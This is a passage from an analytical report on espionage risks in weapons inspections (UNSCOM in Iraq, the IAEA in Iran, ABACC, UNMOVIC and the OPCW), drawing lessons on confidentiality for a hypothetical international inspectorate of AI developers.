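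A day later, American officials admitted that Washington had kept some of the information for itself, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government, but said it had been of little value for that purpose. In March, White House spokesman David Leavy told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change. His claim is hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that the material had been of little value.

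Butler issued a broader denial, telling reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody." Inspectors with recorders hidden in their backpacks were spying on Iraq, but he could honestly have believed that they were doing it only for the UN.

Most details about the scanners and receivers come from officials the newspapers did not name. But the general account is fairly reliable, because the American government confirmed the eavesdropping and both Ekeus and Ritter discussed it openly.

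### Antennas in the camera relays

The evidence is weaker for a separate operation. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post on 2 March 1999 that American intelligence had secretly built eavesdropping equipment into UNSCOM's camera network.

UNSCOM began installing video cameras at Iraqi sites in 1993, and its monitoring system grew to cover more than 300 installations. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes that inspectors had to drive out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which let inspectors see distant factories almost live.

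American technicians built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman, the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relay stations to pick up the microwave signals that linked Iraqi commanders to their troops. Microwaves travel in a narrow beam, often from one hilltop to the next, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them. Relay stations on the ground were much better placed, and the technicians put some near important junctions in the Iraqi army's network.

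The two eavesdropping operations differed in who knew about them and in what they collected. UNSCOM's chairmen knew about the scanners, but Gellman's sources said that Washington told neither Ekeus nor Butler about the antennas. The sources said the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. The antennas collected ordinary military messages that were useful to American war planners but almost useless to UNSCOM. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

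An American official said the United States wanted its own access to Iraqi communications so that it would not have to depend on a multinational body that might change its methods. Officials had considered the damage to arms control if anyone found out, but they went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely.

Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents that described the operation. Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relay stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time", so they should have noticed anything that did not belong. The objection is serious, although an extra antenna is probably easier to miss in a radio relay than in most other places.

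Gellman also reported that UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of radio from the ground when American U-2s flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. Inspectors in the scanner operation were still carrying their tapes out by hand then, so the transmissions probably came from something else. But this evidence also reached the public through Gellman's sources, so it does not independently confirm their account.

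The American government neither confirmed nor denied the report. A week earlier, a State Department spokesman had dismissed talk of American espionage inside UNSCOM, saying it could only serve Saddam's propaganda. When Gellman asked, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all declined to repeat any categorical denial. According to his associates, Butler said privately that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the report was true.

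### From inspection files to bombing targets

On 15 December 1998 Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and UNSCOM's inspectors left the country. The next night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on about 100 targets.

The defence analyst William Arkin studied the Desert Fox target list and corresponded with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, Arkin (1999) found that only 13 of the 100 targets were facilities linked to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 35 belonged to Iraq's air defences, and three were army bases in the south. The remaining 49 were part of the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of individual guard battalions.

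Arkin wrote that the planners had based their target folders on UNSCOM's inspection folders. This is plausible because inspectors planning a surprise visit and planners choosing missile targets need much of the same information, such as which building to pick and which organisation uses it. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American forces, would bomb only sites that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty. This rule was meant to prevent mistakes, but it also made sites that UNSCOM had studied more likely targets than sites it had never found.

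UNSCOM had also catalogued equipment in Iraq's missile factories that Iraq would struggle to replace under sanctions. In *Operation DESERT FOX*, an article published by the US Air Force's university, Conversino (2005) agreed that planners benefited from what UNSCOM had learned about Iraq's weapons and security forces. He cites Arkin, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

It is less clear how much the eavesdropping helped in choosing targets. Lynch wrote in January 1999 that nobody had established whether the recordings had helped, although the strikes had destroyed the headquarters of organisations that the inspectors had listened to. American officials conceded to TIME that the NSA's receivers had picked up details of possible targets, but said these helped only moderately. The United States was already watching Iraq with aircraft and satellites.

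The claim about the folders is worrying even if the recordings made no difference. If true, it means that ordinary inspection records, which UNSCOM needed for its work, helped one of its members bomb the country it had inspected. The Intercept (2015) reported a similar claim by Ritter about UNSCOM's early years. He said that CIA agents on an inspection team used satellite navigation to record the exact positions of military factories that American cruise missiles soon hit.

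### Was Saddam hiding weapons or himself?

One reason President Bill Clinton gave for Desert Fox was that Iraq had kept inspectors out of its ruling party's headquarters. The CIA later found that Saddam had been inside when the inspectors arrived. According to The Intercept, he refused them entry to keep his location secret, not because the building contained anything to hide.

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of fear explains much of Iraq's obstruction. They draw on evidence assembled by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, including tapes of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. In the meetings, officials discussed whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime. At the time, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Ritter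 claimed that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he did not provide proof of everything he alleged.

Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, Special Security Organization sites or similar places. On its own, this does not show whether Saddam was protecting weapons material or himself. The Special Security Organization both hid weapons material and guarded him, so inspectors would expect to be turned away from its offices in either case.

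Many people in Washington preferred the simpler view that Iraq blocked inspectors because it was cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* called Iraq's treatment of its disarmament duties from 1991 to 1998 a charade. This view was largely right for the first few years. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on captured Iraqi records, says Iraq tore a secret uranium enrichment laboratory down to its frame and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also denied putting biological agents into weapons until Kamel's defection made the denial pointless.

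After Kamel defected, Iraq led inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq's major concealment had ended in 1995. A week before Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He had little reason to lie to them, and no stockpiles turned up after the invasion. The intercepted orders from 1996 and 1997 to hide banned material do not fit this account well, but Lippman and Gellman do not say what the material was.

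In the later years, too, Saddam probably had motives other than fear for his safety. *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on his belief that the United States would keep the sanctions whatever he did. American officials encouraged that belief by saying publicly that they wanted him gone. If complying would not end the sanctions, he had little reason to let inspectors into his palaces.

Concealment therefore seems to explain most of the obstruction before August 1995, and the need to protect Saddam himself a large part of it afterwards. UNSCOM could not have known this at the time, because Iraq's behaviour looked much the same from outside once it became more honest. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, along with the records that would have proved their destruction, and had then lied for four years.

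### Borrowed people and equipment

UNSCOM relied on member states for skills and equipment it lacked, and it could not observe everything the equipment did. Its staff knew that the relay stations sent pictures to Baghdad because they received the pictures. If Gellman's account is right, they had no similar evidence of the antennas, and the only people who understood the stations well enough to explain them worked for American intelligence.

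Colonel James Moore, UNSCOM's director of operations, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relay system, because the engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work. Moore was an American Air Force officer on loan, so the government whose engineer he was questioning could also end his job at UNSCOM. Washington eventually recalled him, though Gellman does not say that the clashes were the reason.

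Sharing the intelligence more widely might have exposed the problem, but Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, told Weiner that secret information would stop being useful if every member state could see it. Russia and France had seats on the Security Council and wanted to do business with Iraq. UNSCOM therefore had to accept help that a few governments controlled or make do with much less. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in March 1999 using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

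An international inspectorate for AI security would probably also have to borrow expertise and tools from governments, since governments employ many of the people who know how state hackers work. Suppose a member state's cyber agency lends it a program that searches a developer's servers for stray copies of the model weights. The program has to read file names and network addresses to find them. If it also hid a list of those names and addresses in its results, the inspectors could unknowingly take home a map of the developer's network.

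The developer could reduce this risk by examining the program's code and running it on its own computers, then releasing only the agreed answer. It would have to repeat the examination after every update, because the supplier could add a means of spying while servicing the program. UNSCOM's cameras had been running for almost three years before an upgrade gave American technicians a place to hide their antennas, and the technicians made repeated "maintenance" visits while they worked on the upgrade.

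## Did IAEA inspection data help attackers in Iran?

Iran has long accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, of letting Iranian secrets reach the country's enemies. Nobody has publicly proved this or admitted helping an attacker, whereas American officials eventually admitted that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq for their own purposes. Iran's accusations became much more serious after June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years.

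The accusation that confidential IAEA reports about Iran have leaked is certainly true, since journalists have repeatedly obtained them. These leaks break the agency's promise of secrecy, but they don't show that anyone used inspection data to plan an attack. To prove that, Iran would have to identify a detail that the attackers used, show that the IAEA had it, and rule out other ways they could have learned it.

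### What inspectors recorded and who could read it

The IAEA's main job in Iran was to make sure nobody diverted nuclear material to a bomb. Inspectors measured the uranium, took samples and compared each plant with its declared design. Between visits, the agency relied on cameras and seals that showed whether anyone had opened a container. In June 2025, Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that 120 inspectors covered the country and that Iran accounted for 22% of the agency's inspections worldwide, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA report built on fabricated espionage data by Israel*. Iran had rejected seven other inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed.

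Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, described the secrecy rules in a letter the agency published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and Iran can keep its most sensitive designs in the country and have inspectors study them there. Only staff who need the information for their work may see it, but the agency can also give some of it to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

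Gharibabadi complained that the agency shared the reports too widely. It posted them on a website with more than 1,000 users from all its member states, including people who had left their countries' missions but still had working accounts. He also thought the reports contained too much detail, including amounts of nuclear material down to the gram and how plants were built and run. The rules provided for publishing only summary totals and a list of the facilities that held nuclear material.

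Israel and the United States, which later bombed Iran, both belong to the IAEA. If Gharibabadi described the website correctly, their diplomats could read the reports legitimately, so the information could reach both governments without a leak. The reports contained information that satellite photographs can't provide, such as the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in an underground hall and the weight of the uranium stored there.

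Iran's most plausible complaint is probably that the IAEA's reports helped its attackers, which would not require a spy. But the complaint does not show that military planners used the reports, or that they would have chosen different targets without them. The American strikes of 22 June 2025 hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, which were already among the best-known nuclear sites in the world.

### Leaks to the press

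In September 2005, 20 years before the war, Iran complained to the IAEA that Western media always got the director general's confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack.

In December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential IAEA report that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reported that Gharibabadi blamed the leak on the level of detail in the agency's reports and the way it distributed them. By October 2021 Kamalvandi was calling such releases routine and threatening to review Iran's dealings with the agency, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021).

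The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was unhappy about the leaks too, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). But the leaks continued, and in November 2026 the Associated Press saw a confidential report on Iran that the agency had just sent to its members.

With so many readers, it is hard to tell who was responsible for a leak. An agency official could have passed on the report, but so could a diplomat from any country that wanted to put pressure on Iran. The agency has denied responsibility at least once, in an undated statement rejecting any suggestion that it had leaked parts of Iran's declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

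The leaks are also weak evidence that inspection data helped the attackers, because Israel and the United States would have learned little from a newspaper that they could not read in the agency's own reports. The leaks matter more as evidence that the agency could not control its reports after sending them out.

### The scientists

Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists during the June 2025 war. The following month, Hassan Mohseni Fard, Iran's consul general in India, claimed that Israel was able to kill 16 scientists and researchers because IAEA personnel had leaked information and supplied addresses (Singh, 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*).

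The attackers could easily have learned most of the targeted scientists' names without the IAEA. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, counted 19 dead in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Eleven were on the Israeli military's published list, and ten of those had known university posts. One of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had been on a UN sanctions list since 2007. He had also run Iran's atomic energy organisation, sat in parliament and survived an earlier assassination attempt. Another, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, headed a large university system and had published dozens of papers.

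Israel had a better source than journals and sanctions lists. In 2018 its agents took an archive of Iran's past nuclear weapons work from Tehran. The archive included records of 2003 meetings that quoted both men discussing which parts of the work to hide.

The other eight people are harder to explain because the institute found little public information about them. At least two may not have been targets. One was married to a scientist on the Israeli list, and an explosion in a neighbouring building may have killed another, an AI expert.

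Addresses are also harder to find than names, but an intelligence service that knows where a professor teaches can follow him home. During the war Israel offered rewards to Iranians who would inform on secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors have little reason to write down where a scientist lives. An address list that clearly came from the agency would be strong evidence for Fard's charge, but Iran does not appear to have published one.

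The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists show how dangerous it can be for a rival to know who matters in a secret programme, even if the IAEA had no part in them. Earlier attacks killed six scientists, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020. In 2025 Israel killed far more at once and threatened a much larger group through social media.

At an AI developer, a rival would be more likely to recruit or threaten the people inspectors had identified than to kill them, at least in peacetime. The developer could reduce the danger by identifying staff to inspectors by number rather than name, and by training a second person to do any job that only one employee can do.

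### Documents taken from Israel

In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security commission, claimed that Grossi had given Iran's confidential reports to Israel. He said Iranian intelligence had recovered the same reports from Israel among nearly ten million documents, according to Iran Front Page's *Iranian MP*.

An Iranian report in an Israeli file would show that Israel had the report, but not who supplied it. Israel could have stolen it in Iran, as it stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. If the information had appeared in an IAEA report to members, Israel could have read it there. A document that Iran had sent only to the IAEA would be much better evidence of a leak from the agency, especially if it carried a mark that appeared on no other copy.

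Iran gave some documents to a news outlet around the time the IAEA's Board was preparing to censure the country in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post examined them and found public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, routine correspondence between him and the Israeli ambassador to the agency, and the ambassador's personal emails. It found no evidence that Grossi had failed in his duty. The newspaper is Israeli and hardly neutral, but Iran chose which documents to release and had a strong incentive to choose damaging ones.

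There is better evidence that Israel gave information to the IAEA than that IAEA data reached Iran's attackers. Israel gave the agency documents from the seized archive in 2018, and Grossi later pressed Iran about undeclared sites. Iran complained in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency had based its conclusions about several places on Israeli claims and photographs. Grossi has said that the agency did its own checks and did not simply accept the Israeli documents.

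An intelligence service that gives inspectors a tip can still learn something from what they find. Kamalvandi said inspectors at Turquzabad, a warehouse area, had used lasers to find particular coordinates, which suggested to him that they were looking for a specific place. The agency found uranium particles there, and Iran says saboteurs probably planted them. If Israel had supplied the location, it would have learned from the published finding that its source was good. A rival could similarly suggest that inspectors at an AI developer look at a particular server, then use their report to check whether its spy inside the company was reliable.

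### Microchips in shoes

Nabavian also claimed that searches of IAEA inspectors at nuclear sites had found microchips in their shoes, and asked what the inspectors were trying to monitor. The remarks quoted by Iran Front Page include no date, site or inspector's name, and no description of what the chips could do.

A chip in a shoe may be innocent, since manufacturers and shops use small radio tags to track stock. It could also be a tracking device, possibly one the wearer didn't know about. So far, the charge rests on little more than a politician's word. Iran could resolve much of the uncertainty by letting independent engineers examine a chip, since they could probably tell whether it recorded positions or only identified a pair of shoes.

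### The first site struck

Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more specific accusation in November 2025. He said Israel had first struck a plant that made fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that "information about this location was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility*.

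This cannot be literally true, because the Iranians who built the plant and worked there also knew where it was. Any of them could have revealed the location to Israel, knowingly or not. Eslami also said that the facilities Israel hit were under IAEA monitoring, so the plant would have been eligible for the list of facilities that the agency could publish. Such a list would give someone with satellite photographs a good place to start, though it does not identify the right building.

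Israel's other targets suggest that it had less need of the IAEA as a source. Israeli media reported strikes on 1,480 military targets in 12 days, and Iranian outlets said Israel had killed 30 senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guards. Nuclear inspectors could not have supplied most of those locations. The Institute for Science and International Security also reported that Israel had destroyed a copy of Iran's nuclear archive in the basement of a headquarters in Tehran. If Israeli intelligence could locate those files, it could presumably locate a fuel plant without the IAEA's help.

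Eslami was also suspicious because inspectors were due at one of the sites on the morning of the attack. The site was probably a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told the IAEA about only that month. The inspectors cancelled their visit when the strikes began. More than a year later, the IAEA reported that it still did not know the plant's exact location, so it is hard to see how it could have given the location to Israel. The attack also came a day after the Board voted to censure Iran, and the vote may have influenced the timing more than the planned inspection did.

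None of this rules out a leak from the agency about the fuel plant. Israel may have had several sources on the building, including one at the agency. But Eslami's claim depends on Israel having had no other source, which he has not shown.

### The charge of sabotage

On 8 September 2026 Iran told the IAEA Board that past confidentiality breaches at the agency had exposed information that others later used for sabotage at nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). The longer Persian text published by Javan Online does not name a facility, a leaked document or a saboteur.

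Without a specific case to examine, outsiders cannot test the claim that IAEA inspection data helped attackers. The 2020 leak about Natanz revealed that new centrifuges were on the way, which might have helped a saboteur decide when to strike. But the saboteur would also have needed an employee, a supplier or some other way to get a bomb into the plant, and knowing how many centrifuges Iran planned to install would not have provided that.

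That month, Iran also complained that Grossi's latest report had again disclosed secret information about the type and location of its nuclear stockpiles without its consent, according to Mehr News Agency. In March 2026, its mission in Vienna had criticised Grossi for talking publicly about where the material was. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* quoted him as saying that the new Isfahan plant was underground and that inspectors had not visited it.

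Grossi had good reason to explain what his agency could not verify, because governments worried that Iran might build a bomb and the location and condition of its uranium mattered to them. In a war, the same explanation may also interest someone choosing a target. An AI inspectorate would have this problem if it announced that it could not get into one room of a data centre. It would be warning the other treaty members of possible cheating, but also telling thieves which room to investigate.

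### When Iran read the inspectors' files

While Iran was accusing the IAEA of failing to protect Iranian secrets, the agency said in a confidential report on 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iranian authorities had collected and analysed highly sensitive IAEA documents. Grossi confirmed the finding days later and said the incident dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*.

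Inspection also creates a risk for the inspecting side. A government that reads the inspectors' files may learn which sites they suspect, what evidence they have and what they plan to ask. It can then prepare an answer that fits what the inspectors know, or clean up a building before they request access. The evidence behind the agency's finding is not public, so outsiders have to take the agency's word for it, much as they have to take Iran's word for some of its charges. But the agency stated the finding definitively in a formal report, and Grossi stood by it in public.

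The finding also makes one version of Iran's complaint more believable. If Iran could obtain sensitive IAEA documents, Israeli or American intelligence might have done the same. Inspection data could then have reached an attacker without any inspector breaking the rules. This is only a possibility, but it would call for a different remedy, because vetting inspectors more carefully would not stop a foreign service from stealing files from the agency's computers.

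### How the inspections stopped

The IAEA stopped its checks when the war began on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation. The inspectors left on 4 July, according to Iran International's *Tehran faults UN nuclear watchdog over response to Israeli, US attacks* (2025).

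The new law stopped inspectors' visits, reporting and the installation of cameras, and the agency's existing cameras came down. An anonymous analyst in Tehran explained for the Stimson Center that the law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council decide on future cooperation and made that cooperation depend partly on the safety of nuclear sites. In Cairo that September, Iran and the agency agreed on steps towards new inspections. But after the agency's Board passed a resolution critical of Iran in November, Iran considered the agreement finished.

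On 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable, Sentinel Colorado reported. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a letter that Iran's UN mission published, Iran's foreign minister later complained to the UN about repeated strikes near the working nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

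By June the IAEA still could not inspect the sites damaged a year earlier, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Inspectors did visit Bushehr in September. That month Iran called it "irrational" to expect routine inspections under attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

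The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA it could not even discuss new monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran still promised to resume inspections once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and told the agency to make sure nobody disclosed or misused what the agency knew. The offer suggests that Washington was looking for its own informants, but it also gave anyone with access to IAEA files a reason to sell them.

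### The price of an unproven suspicion

The bombing and the threat of further attacks probably did far more to stop inspections than the suspicion of spying. Iran was also angry that the IAEA had not condemned the attacks. But the suspicion gives Iran another reason to refuse inspections, and the agency has no obvious way to dispel it. The agency would have to show that none of its inspectors, officials or website users had passed anything on, and while it can check its own staff, it cannot search member states' intelligence files.

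Israel could clear the IAEA by explaining how it found its targets, but that would expose its agents and methods. Iran's security services also have a motive to blame foreign inspectors, because otherwise they would have to admit how many Iranians may have been working for Israel. The accusation can therefore last for years without anyone producing the evidence to settle it, and UNSCOM's history in Iraq makes it harder to dismiss.

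Some of the remedies would make inspections less useful. In 2021 Gharibabadi wanted the agency to leave detailed findings out of its reports and publish nothing about Iran without its consent. This would have given outsiders less to exploit, but other governments would also have had less reason to believe the agency's conclusions.

The lack of inspections has already left large gaps in what the IAEA knows about Iran's uranium. When the agency last checked, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi estimated this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it since June 2025. The agency has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets it account for material between visits. Even if inspectors return, they may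 never be able to reconstruct everything that happened while they were away.

An AI inspectorate could face a similar suspicion after the first theft from a developer it has inspected. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights six weeks after an inspection, using a maintenance link that 300 employees and eight inspectors knew about. If one of them told the thief, and all were equally likely to, the chance that it was an inspector is less than 3%. If each inspector was ten times as likely as an employee to tell the thief, the chance rises to 21%. The government would have good reason to investigate the inspectors, but the source would still more likely be an employee.

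The developer could improve on these odds by changing passwords and settings soon after each visit and recording when it did so. If the thief used a password created a week after the inspectors left, that password could not have come from their notes. The thief might still have learned from the notes which employee to ask for it.

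## Are neutral inspectors safer than a rival's inspectors?

Iraq accused UNSCOM, which borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, of helping its enemies, and Iran accused the IAEA of the same, although the IAEA employs its own inspectors. A government that agrees to open an AI developer to inspection would therefore have to consider carefully whom to admit. It could admit the rival's own officials, as parties to the missile treaties did, the staff of an international body who answer to no government, or a team that the two rivals run together.

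The best-known joint body is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries set up in 1991 after years of each worrying that the other might build a bomb.

### Who the inspectors answer to

| | Rival's inspectors (New START) | International body (OPCW) | Joint body (ABACC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | The rival government | The OPCW | Mostly institutions in the inspector's own country, though ABACC directs the mission |
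| **Who can refuse an inspector** | The host | The host | A commission with two members from each country, which picks from the names both propose |
| **Who holds the records** | Both governments | The OPCW, except for papers that stay at the site | ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro |
| **Who sees the raw findings** | The rival government | OPCW staff who need them | The secretariat, which also reports to the IAEA |
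| **Who punishes a leak** | The rival government | The head of the OPCW, and sometimes a court | Mainly the inspector's own government |

Under New START, inspectors could properly report everything they learned to their own government, Russian or American, so the host could only limit what they saw. An inspector from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) who reported everything to their home government would be breaking a personal secrecy agreement, and the host would have someone to complain to.

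The OPCW's confidentiality policy requires the organisation's head to investigate any leak that a member state alleges. The head can suspend a suspect and stop their pay during the investigation. Former employees can lose money from their retirement fund and the right to work for the OPCW again. However, the head can consider lifting an inspector's immunity from prosecution only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and the investigation has established who was responsible.

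A court then has to take the case. If the inspector has gone home to the country that received the secrets, its government may be reluctant to prosecute. If a member state's own official leaked the information, that same state is supposed to take legal action under the policy. These penalties might deter a careless employee or one who wants to sell secrets, but they do little to deter a spy whose government will protect them.

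### Neighbours who inspect each other

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and vice versa. Its two top officials come from different countries and swap posts every year. The IAEA inspects the same plants under an agreement with both countries and ABACC, so neither country has to rely only on its neighbour's assurances.

The arrangement has lasted more than three decades, but the two countries had begun to trust each other before it started. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, which had grown out of secret programmes. Both governments also had a reason to make their own system work, because they disliked outside pressure to accept wider international inspections. The United States and China have no comparable history of opening their most sensitive AI sites to each other.

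Even with that trust, Brazil protected its best technology. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new Resende plant. The agency settled for access to the pipes and other equipment around them, which still let inspectors account for the uranium.

ABACC is therefore good evidence that two former rivals can run an inspectorate that neither controls. It is weaker evidence about the risk of theft, because its inspectors mainly account for nuclear material and do not assess how someone might steal it.

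### How the UN replaced UNSCOM

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA.

According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the close involvement of some governments in UNSCOM created a strong perception that the United States, and perhaps to a lesser degree Britain, influenced the commission. Iraq banned American inspectors for a time. UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate must be completely independent and be seen as such.

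Blix's plan, which the United Nations (2000) sent to the Security Council, made most of the staff UN employees. The UN Charter forbids such employees to take instructions from any government. When UNMOVIC needed outside specialists, it would choose them from a list of people it had already trained and give them UN contracts. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. Only staff who needed to know would learn where and when inspections would happen, so fewer people could warn Iraq or tell their own governments.

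Blix also changed how inspectors handled intelligence. The plan required that "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC, although it allowed discussions to clarify a tip, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* reported. A government was therefore no longer entitled to the inspectors' notes in return for a tip.

The Institute for Science and International Security thought refusing to share information with governments would be a mistake. Earlier inspectors had routinely asked supplier countries for more information about equipment they found that had both civilian and military uses. Governments could also use the inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws. AI inspectors might likewise need outside help if they found a suspicious component in a security chip. The manufacturer might be the only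 organisation able to explain it, but asking would reveal to an outsider what the developer uses and what worries the inspectors.

The reforms limited what governments got back from UNMOVIC, but it still depended partly on the intelligence they chose to share. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors needed information from intelligence agencies and defectors in a society as closed as Iraq. In the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he said that a tip from an intelligence agency had led inspectors to a stash of documents.

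Making the inspectorate more independent also meant losing experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the time Blix wrote his plan, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC. Blix resisted them. Demands for neutral staff can therefore help a host that just wants less capable inspectors.

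UNMOVIC inspected Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003, so its reforms had a short trial. No spying operation on the scale of UNSCOM's became public, but Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home. He could not prove it, though the suspicion makes sense, because a government that can no longer get findings from its own people has more reason to steal them.

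### What neutral inspectors can keep from a rival

The best argument for a neutral body is that it can see how a developer protects its models and tell the rival only whether the protection is good enough. A rival told that the developer "meets the agreed standard" learns much less than one whose own officials have studied the alarm system. If the developer fails, the body need not tell the rival why.

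Working for a neutral body cannot guarantee that inspectors are independent of their home governments, because they keep their nationality, families and career prospects. An engineer on a five-year contract may hope to return to a government laboratory. A government can also put pressure on an engineer's relatives at home, even if the engineer does not want to help it.

In 1991 Greco found few alleged cases of misconduct by IAEA staff, none of them very significant, and thought the agency might be too secretive. That record suggests ordinary carelessness was rare, but it provides little evidence about skilled spies, because they try to avoid detection.

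The rival may also refuse to believe a neutral inspector's verdict if it can't see the evidence. In March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that his inspectors needed months to finish the main remaining tasks in Iraq. The United States invaded about two weeks later. American leaders had other reasons for going to war, but the episode shows that neutral inspectors can do little when a powerful government prefers its own conclusions.

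### Why a declared rival can be easier to handle

With a rival's inspectors, the host at least knows whom to watch. It can assume that everything they see will reach an intelligence service, then hide what it can and change passwords as soon as they leave. It can also retaliate directly if they misbehave, since its own inspectors visit the other side. Only one foreign government gets the findings, whereas an international body may have dozens of members asking for reports.

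A developer may be less careful around a neutral team than around a rival's. Suppose it would show a rival's team 20 sensitive details, all of which would reach the rival, but would show a neutral team 50 because it trusts that team more. If there is a 30% chance that the rival has an agent on the neutral team who passes on everything, the average loss is 15 details, so the neutral team is safer. If the chance is 50%, the average loss is 25, so the rival's team is safer.

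These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the host should prepare for neutral inspectors almost as carefully as for hostile ones. Neutral inspectors are then safer, because what they learn might reach the rival, while the rival's own inspectors would certainly report what they learn. But if neutral inspectors see as little as a rival's would, they may be no better able to judge the developer's security.

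### The spies in the hotel car park

A neutral body also gathers secrets from many places into one location that every intelligence service knows. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, and the Netherlands expelled them.

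The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Dutch officials said the four men had also planned to visit a Swiss laboratory that tested samples for the OPCW. Russia called their trip routine, but the equipment in the car makes that hard to believe.

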